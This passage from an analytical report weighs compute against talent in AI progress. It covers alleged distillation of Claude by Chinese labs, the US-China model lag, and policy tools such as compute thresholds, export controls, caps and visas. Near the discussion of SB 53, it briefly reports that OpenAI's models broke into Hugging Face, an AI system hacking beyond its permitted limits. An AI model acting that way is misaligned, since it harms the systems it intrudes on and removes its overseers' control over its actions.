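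Anthropic said it identified the labs from technical records such as internet addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade other answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades in reinforcement learning. MiniMax mostly sought coding skills. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

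In June Anthropic made a similar charge against Alibaba in a letter to US senators, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. The last column below uses Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange:

| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
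| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million | 290 billion |

By September the figure for Alibaba had reached 151 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

The alleged amounts differ so much that the accusation matters more for some labs than for others. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so Claude's answers can explain only a little of DeepSeek's success. Lambert thinks MiniMax's much larger total could have meaningfully improved the later stages of its training.

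In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, naming StepFun and Z.ai as well and calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. At least one part of the advisory is unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after both DeepSeek models were public. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the release dates still don't fit the period they give.

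In a report of 10 September, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had mishandled their own users' data by passing it to Claude (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

The accused companies had not responded to the accusations by mid-July, according to Сизов, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, telling the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its web data might contain some text written by other companies' AI.

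A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the US allegations of distillation groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Several outside researchers saw no evidence of distillation behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and pointed to the company's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

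The ministry's point that distillation is common does not rebut Anthropic's detailed charge that the labs used fake accounts. But Anthropic's evidence is mostly about what the labs requested, not how much the answers improved their models. Anthropic also supports export controls, so it has an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying.

### What labs keep to themselves

Labs publish less than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, training data and compute, while its GPT-4 report left all of these out, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. At the faster rate in the table above, six months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having about three times as much compute.

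Anthropic may have had a more valuable secret in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and, after interviewing the people responsible, concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It would not describe the advance because the details were "research-sensitive". According to the analysis, Anthropic probably also used more training compute.

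The talent view predicts this kind of lead, but it doesn't seem to have lasted long. By August, OpenAI and SpaceXAI each had a public model within two points of Anthropic's best on the Intelligence Index. They may have discovered the same advance or a different one, or simply used more chips.

Anthropic guarded its research just as closely when METR studied the company that autumn. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied that the information could speed up other developers and declined to give the committee the full report, while accepting that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. It could be wrong, and a company preparing to sell shares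 might withhold such details anyway.

Mertens and colleagues found developer effects that would be surprising if every lab used the same methods. But they assume in their equation that a developer's advantage lasts, so their statistical analysis cannot test whether it does.

### Does copying close a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI argues that copying rarely makes up for a large shortage of compute, because labs with more compute can also learn from labs with less.

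A simple formula shows how far this argument goes:

gap in effective compute = compute ratio × (rich lab's private gains ÷ poor lab's private gains)

If two labs learn everything the other knows, any advantage from talent disappears and only the compute gap remains. Suppose the larger lab has ten times the compute. Its private methods make training 6 times as efficient, and the smaller lab's make it twice as efficient. The gap in effective compute is 10 × 6 ÷ 2, or 30, and complete copying reduces it to 10. If the methods were swapped, the gap would start at about 3.3 and copying would widen it to 10.

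The exchange of methods may favour the richer labs. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they discover, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use it immediately, whereas the American labs' methods leak out slowly.

Distillation is less symmetrical, because the lab with the best model has no stronger model to copy. It isn't entirely one-way, since Thinking Machines Lab used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling, and Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has made the same complaint about American firms that those firms make about Chinese ones. Still, the weaker lab gains more. If distillation makes its training three times as efficient, a tenfold gap shrinks to about 3.3-fold.

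The symmetry argument is weakest on research costs. Final training runs accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If copying had let a follower skip every experiment, it could have paid for equally large final runs with a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget.

Epoch AI replies that followers still spend most of their R&D compute on experiments. But they spend a somewhat larger share on final training runs than leaders do, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. At those shares, a tenfold gap in R&D spending means a gap of about 7.8-fold or 4.2-fold in spending on final runs. A threefold gain from distillation would narrow that to about 2.6-fold or 1.4-fold, which one good idea could close.

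That case favours the follower. Z.ai and MiniMax may spend less on experiments because they have fewer researchers, rather than because they copy, and the threefold gain is only a guess. Still, the case makes Epoch AI's conclusion less certain for labs that are content to match what was recently the best model.

Overtaking the leader is harder, because a follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect its answers and then train on them. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months for the training run. The leader can also refuse to sell its best model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, which left its competitors with weaker Claude models to copy.

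## Why are Chinese labs only months behind with a fraction of the compute?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, which has a very large supply of trained AI researchers. This is a rough natural experiment, because Chinese labs should be far behind if compute alone decides who leads and about level if talent alone does. They are a few months behind with perhaps a ninth of the compute. However, the frontier moves so fast that even a large chip shortage should put them only months behind, so the small gap is not strong evidence that talent matters more than compute.

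### Compute in the two countries

Most estimates of the compute gap lie between sevenfold and tenfold, though they measure different things. Parrack compares whole countries and puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1 without explaining where the number comes from. Epoch AI's tenfold figure instead compares Anthropic with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. It leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much richer.

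Parrack also estimates that a leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Both of Parrack's ratios can be right if American compute is spread over more labs and customers.

China makes few advanced chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. If Huawei were China's only source, the gap in computing power would be heading toward roughly 40- to 110-fold.

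Chinese companies have other sources of compute, some of them legal. The Institute for Progress criticised $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that US rules then allowed. Smuggling adds a lot more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

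*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, about five times the capacity of Colossus 1. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

### How far behind the models are

Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Emberson placed models on an index that combines many benchmarks, then measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score. Yusuf Mahmood cited the seven-month average in testimony to a House committee.

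Wang's estimate of six to nine months, again given without a method, is longer than that average. DeepSeek's estimate for V4-Pro (three to six months) and Raschka's for Kimi K3.1 Pro (93 days) are shorter.

Some of the disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. A lab that releases a model every six months and is three months behind on each release day will be nine months behind just before its next release.

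A percentage gap is harder to interpret than a gap in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A fall of a third in one month probably reflects a few new models more than a change in what the two countries can do.

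According to Futurism, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the top American model scored 2.7 percent higher than the top Chinese model in March, based on user votes. The scores work like chess ratings, so the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary. If the American model scored about 1,500, it led by about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time.

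### Where the researchers work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* looked at more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

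China has overtaken the United States by this count. But the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the 2025 data, while China had a net loss of 1,729, and the United States keeps 89 percent of those it educates.

NeurIPS authors are an unreliable proxy for the people who build frontier models, though. Many work in universities, and the leading American labs publish less than they used to, so counting papers may miss some of those labs' best staff. American labs also pay more than Chinese ones, about twice as much for junior researchers even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.

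Even if the count is right, China's extra labour makes up for little of the compute gap. By Greenblatt's formula, a lab would progress at 57 percent of the pace of a rival with equal labour and 3.5 times the research compute. Giving the lab a fifth more labour, which is China's advantage in the Carnegie data, raises this to 63 percent. That is generous, because it treats adding people as equivalent to making the existing people work faster.

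### How many months should a tenfold gap cost?

Suppose that a leader and a follower both increase their compute by a factor *g* each year. Both also adopt the same better methods, which raise efficiency by a factor *a* each year. Effective compute then grows by *g* × *a* for each of them. A follower with a *k*-fold shortage of compute reaches the leader's present position once its effective compute has grown *k*-fold, so:

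lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln(*g* × *a*)

Older estimates put *g* at about 4.5 and *a* at about 3. A tenfold compute gap would then leave the follower about 11 months behind. If nobody's methods improved, so that *a* was 1, the lag would be about 18 months. Shared improvements help the follower because they let it match the leader's old results sooner.

Both numbers now look out of date. The roughly fivefold growth in training compute from GPT-4 to Anthropic's 2026 models gives a *g* of only 1.6 for single training runs, while Anthropic's spending on all compute has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for *a* has risen to 10, with a very wide range around it. The table gives the predicted lag in months:

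| Compute gap | *g* = 4.5, *a* = 3 | *g* = 4, *a* = 10 | *g* = 1.6, *a* = 10 | *g* = 1.6, *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 7-fold | 9 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 7 | 10 | 18 |

The second column of predictions (*g* = 4, *a* = 10) is probably the most relevant, because the estimates of *k* compare total compute rather than single runs. In that column, a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of seven months, exactly the average that Emberson measured. That agreement is partly luck, because *a* is so uncertain. But the predictions for Parrack's 3.5-fold gap between labs range from four to ten months across the row, which is close to the observed range and leaves hardly anything for unusual talent to explain.

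The formula can also convert a lag into a gap in effective compute. If effective compute grows between 13.5-fold and 40-fold a year, as in the first two columns, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of 4.6-fold to 8.6-fold. A Chinese lab with a tenth of its American rival's compute would therefore have to get only 1.2 to 2.2 times as much out of each chip to be seven months behind. To be three months behind, it would have to get four to five times as much.

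This argument depends heavily on the assumption that both sides share the same methods. Parrack guesses that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes a lab's research about 1.9 times as fast. If that had applied since 2023 and nobody had copied anything, an American efficiency gain of threefold a year would have meant a Chinese gain of about 1.8-fold. The gap in efficiency would have widened 1.7-fold every year, to almost fivefold after three years. Epoch AI's data instead show a fairly steady lag, so either methods spread or Chinese researchers are better than one would expect from their compute.

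*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours the first explanation. It argues that neither country can get far ahead on methods because labs constantly take each other's algorithmic secrets, and that finding new algorithms takes compute. It also says the United States is probably ahead on algorithms. If this account is right, the small lag still depends on talented researchers, many of whom work in California.

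### Copying, foreign chips and hidden models

The formula already accounts for copying a rival's methods, but not for distillation, which is training on a rival's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap severalfold. If that is right, distillation would be enough to explain the leftover factor of 1.2 to 2.2, and perhaps the factor of four or five as well.

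Better engineering would also let Chinese labs stay only months behind with less compute, so we can't tell from the lag alone whether the cause is engineering or training on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts do not think training on American models is the only explanation, and DeepSeek's designs are good evidence that Chinese labs can save compute on their own.

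tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, training tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage and researchers who return home. This is a useful way to see the flaw in the natural experiment. The controls were meant to separate Chinese researchers from American technology, and they did so only partly.

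Smuggled chips have little effect on the lag. If China lost a third of its compute, the gap would grow from ninefold to 13.5-fold, adding only one to two months to the lag under the first two sets of assumptions in the table. Rented chips could matter more for particular labs. When a Chinese company trains its models on rented chips in a foreign data centre, a count of chips inside China leaves out that compute, so the compute gap between labs may be smaller than the gap between countries.

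Chinese labs can also concentrate their compute on a single training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any one run. For example, at the utilisation assumed earlier, 5 percent of the median estimate of smuggled chips, or 33,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Few chips would be left for experiments and customers, where a shortage hurts more.

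The two remaining explanations suggest that the true lag is longer than it looks. Benchmarks may overstate how close Chinese labs are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. The narrowing gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported was due in large part to one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which topped a ranking for coding agents. A lab can match its rivals on coding and still be a year behind on work that needs broad knowledge.

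American labs also have models that nobody outside the labs can test. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored about seven points above its best public one on the company's own index. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the public lag should be adjusted only for the difference in how long each side waits to release. If American labs hold their best models three months longer than Chinese labs do, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six.

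### What Chinese developers say limits them

IFP quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that money "has never been the problem" and that the problem is the bans on advanced chips. Tang Jie of Z.ai said more recently that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote an enormous amount of compute to research.

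The executives' complaint fits the evidence that Chinese labs can get enough compute for one good training run more easily than for all the other work around it, even though executives have an obvious reason to blame a foreign government when their labs are behind.

Liang's remark about money may not apply to other companies, because DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Stanford reports that private investment in AI that year was 21 times as large in the United States as in China, although this figure excludes Chinese state funding. Some of the compute gap would therefore exist even without export controls, and the controls may also have discouraged investors.

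Chinese labs have faced a harsher test since November 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American labs clamping down together on methods those labs had relied on, including rented chips and distillation. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to Reuters reporting cited in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, has missed its planned November release, but the new chip rule was only days old by then, so it can't explain much of the delay, and American labs miss release dates too.

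According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all foreign compute. If each release takes a fixed amount of computing, foreign chips supply at least half of what Moonshot uses. With 12 months between releases, a lab that is three months behind on release day would be 15 months behind just before its next release, instead of nine, and its average lag would rise from six months to nine.

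That forecast comes from unnamed sources at a company that would like the rules relaxed, but the lag over the next year will show whether it was roughly right. Explaining the result will be harder, because Chinese labs are losing access to American chips and to the outputs of American models at the same time.

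## What does each view imply for governing AI?

A government that wants to slow, inspect or outpace an AI developer can act on its chips or its people. Most existing rules are about chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation, which is that compute matters a lot and is easy to control.

### Is talent as easy to control as compute?

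Sastry and colleagues list four properties of compute that are useful for governance. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and operations. Its supply is concentrated, because Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs.

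Talent only partly has these properties. Individual researchers are easy to find, and the Carnegie Endowment traced thousands of them from conference papers. But an important team can look like any other small company. DeepSeek had about 150 employees when it released V3. By contrast, 33,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months, would draw about 46 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling.

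A country can refuse a researcher a visa, and a lab that hires someone keeps them from working for a rival. Researchers' knowledge is much harder to withhold, because explaining a method to a second lab does not take it away from the first. Talent is also difficult to measure. A law can set a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but a limit of 500 researchers would count a new graduate the same as Noam Shazeer. Although the leading researchers work for a few firms, universities in many countries train new ones.

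Governments might choose to regulate chips even if talent were the limiting input, so the popularity of compute controls is weak evidence that compute decides who leads. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer's inventors used about as much compute as earlier researchers had.

### Training thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency,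 safety plans and incident reports.

These thresholds assume that the size of one training run is a good guide to how dangerous a model could be. Estimates from earlier in this report show how some well-known models compare with them:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, pretraining only | just under | no |
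| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25, pretraining only | just over | no |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Most 2026 Claude models | up to 10^26 | probably | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

Whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold can depend on which compute is counted. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and the EU AI Act's preamble also mentions the compute used to generate synthetic data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's original run would need only 3 percent more compute to cross the EU threshold, so the later stages of training probably pushed the model past it.

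Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. California counts compute in a fairly similar way, so most of these models probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer subject to the law, and Vladimir Nesov thinks the largest Claude models may have exceeded it. Anthropic has also published a compliance plan under SB 53. But the law requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic could release a very capable model below the threshold without publishing a report.

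A fixed threshold also becomes easier to stay under as methods improve. If a model takes *C* FLOP to train today and efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, the time until developers can match it with less than the threshold *T* is:

years = ln(*C* ÷ *T*) ÷ ln *a*

Suppose that training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Nesov uses as an example. If efficiency triples each year, developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding California's compute threshold after a year, and without exceeding the EU's after about three years. With tenfold annual gains, the times fall to about 6 and 18 months. Epoch AI warns that estimates of algorithmic progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their assumptions changed. If many efficiency gains depend on scale, smaller training runs benefit less, and the thresholds will keep covering equally capable models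 for longer.

Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but then more small companies have to comply. The European Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still faces. One alternative, proposed by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in 2025, is to regulate developers according to their total spending on AI research. This would cover a lab that trains modest final models after an enormous number of experiments, as well as a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has little or no revenue and would therefore avoid SB 53's duties for large developers.

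Even a well-chosen threshold determines only who has duties, and those duties can be too narrow. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state did not think the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had to be reported under SB 53. The reason was probably the law's narrow reporting duty rather than compute, because the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

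### Export controls and rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally import an Nvidia chip could often rent one abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the US Commerce Department said its export rules did not apply to cloud computing. The department confirmed this in 2014.

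Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

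The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips would take 17 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But in about five months they could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3.

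Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one network among several sites. The rule also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers after delivery. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. To reduce smuggling, the rule requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

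Companies could still get around this rule. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of 44 unconnected operators would have 33,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. Chips spread out like this are poorly suited to one very large training run, but they would work for experiments. Suppliers also need a licence only if they know how the data centre will use the chips, which gives customers a reason to conceal their plans by buying through resellers.

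Export controls work only if compute limits what Chinese labs can do and the labs cannot get enough of it elsewhere. Good domestic chips or large-scale smuggling would defeat the controls, and distillation would weaken them. Barnett doubts that the controls can slow China's algorithmic progress much, because Chinese labs already have enough hardware for the kind of experiments that led to most published innovations. This argument is convincing for individual discoveries, but less so for the overall pace of research, which depends on how many experiments a lab can run.

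The lag formula from the previous section suggests that if the new rule halved Chinese labs' compute and nothing else changed, they would fall only another two to three months behind at the growth rates that seem most plausible. That is a modest gain for such a disruptive policy. Supporters can reply that measuring the lag in months leaves out the main benefit. Parrack points out that if American and Chinese models were equally good, a ninefold advantage in compute would still let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers.

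### Caps on research compute

Some proposals would limit what leading labs do, rather than what their rivals can buy. Parrack considers a cap on the compute that American labs use for research and development, which would still let them serve customers. Parrack argues that the United States could accept such a cap because its lead in compute is worth several years and its lead in research only a few months.

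If, as Parrack estimates, a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much research compute as a Chinese counterpart, it could give up 70 percent of that compute and still keep pace. If it kept twice as much as its rival, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast, by Parrack's estimates, and could use the rest for safety and security.

One objection is that China might pool its labs' compute when American companies can't. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China put half a unit into a single research project, the United States could match it with about 6 percent of its own compute and have 17 times as much left as China. But American compute belongs to competing companies, and a cap could prevent any one of them from matching a pooled Chinese effort. Parrack's proposal also relies on export controls remaining effective.

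A cap on research compute can slow AI progress only if compute limits the pace of research, and Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic suggests that it partly does. In Greenblatt's formula, halving a lab's research compute slows its progress by 27 percent. To halve the pace, a cap would have to remove almost four-fifths of the lab's research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts a larger effect over the long run. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

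Researchers could partly defeat a cap on compute by designing experiments that need less of it. Barnett discusses a hypothetical budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, equivalent to running one or two H100s continuously. FlashAttention's experiments would have fitted within one month's budget. Parrack has much larger budgets in mind, but the example shows how strict a cap would have to be to stop discoveries altogether. Barnett therefore suggests combining caps with other legal measures.

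A cap on a few labs might also miss other developers. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a company outside the cap could move chips into research. Because research and serving use the same chips, inspectors would need to see what each lab is running. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to check such figures.

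OpenAI proposes limiting results instead. As Kaplan describes it, each lab would promise not to cross an agreed level of pretraining loss, or of other measures, until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms. But it does not cover reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's concern that limiting pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning and create new safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors.

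### Objections to controlling compute

The most serious objection to governing AI by monitoring compute is that better algorithms will let people build dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to notice. The forum user backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on such monitoring. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another forum user concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

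A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take almost 13 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, it would take about 15 months. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful capabilities require, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10^26 FLOP. Secret projects also need compute for experiments, unless other labs have published the methods. Monitoring large clusters can therefore still delay secret projects, but publishing every algorithmic advance would shorten the delay.

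Inspectors could watch smaller clusters too, though this would intrude on many more people. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute can threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. That advice is sensible, but it becomes harder to follow as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

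Export controls can also encourage rivals to build their own chips. This is a drawback over a decade or more, but it is less worrying over the next year or two because Huawei's expected output in 2026 is tiny compared with American supply.

### Visas, fees and travel limits

If talent is the limiting input, a country should try to attract and keep researchers. US policy has sometimes done the opposite. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many skilled foreign workers use. The fee applied to workers outside the country and was initially set to last one year.

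A frontier lab could easily pay the $100,000 fee, which is less than the average monthly cost of an Anthropic employee. For a university, the fee could exceed a postdoctoral researcher's annual salary. It is therefore more likely to hurt universities, which train future researchers, than the leading labs. Large labs can also employ people in London or Zurich if they cannot bring them to California.

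China has tried to keep researchers from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Around the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits make sense only if key people know things that rivals do not. But rivals can learn the same things from papers and open-weight models or discover them independently, and DeepSeek publishes much of what its researchers learn. Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to return if they expect to lose their freedom to travel.

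Keeping people out can backfire more badly than withholding chips, because a researcher whom the United States turns away may go to work for a competitor, whereas Nvidia simply sells the chip to another customer. American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, for example, of communist sympathies and kept him under restrictions for five years. They let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

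The best argument for a generous visa policy is that skilled people are useful whichever view is right, since even the lab with the most compute needs someone to decide which experiments to run. But immigration changes the supply of researchers slowly, and it doesn't ensure that they work safely.

### Staff who report dangers

Employees know things that regulators can't learn by counting chips, such as whether a lab ignored a worrying test result. Protecting employees who report such problems assumes that labs depend on staff who understand the risks and that some of them will speak up. Such protection could also support compute controls, because a training project is harder to hide if any engineer on it can safely contact a regulator.

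SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, but it protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

Companies reasonably object that broad whistleblower protection could expose trade secrets, or that one employee might badly misjudge a risk. Letting staff report confidentially to a regulator, rather than to the public, would address much of this. Automation is a harder problem because, as AI does more of the research, fewer people will see what a lab is doing, and protecting employees who report will help less.

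### Would resignations slow a lab?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged employees who care about safety to leave frontier labs. If talent is scarce, losing enough people should slow a lab down.

An ordinary wave of resignations would probably have little effect on a lab's progress. Greenblatt's formula implies that if a tenth of the lab's researchers left, progress would slow by at most 6 percent, assuming they were of average skill. The effect would be smaller if the lab hired replacements or gave more work to AI. Losing the few people who know how to run the lab's largest training jobs would do more damage, particularly just before a run.

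The strongest objection to resigning is that the people most likely to answer Bengio's call include many who work on making models safe. If a lab has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and 50 of the safety researchers resign, it loses half its safety staff while its models may improve as fast as before. A supporter of resigning could reply that safety staff make a reckless company look responsible, and that resignations clearly warn politicians and the public.

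People who leave an AI developer can also speed up the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and the company they started is now one of the two leading developers. Departures would slow the field only if people stayed out of frontier development rather than changing employers.

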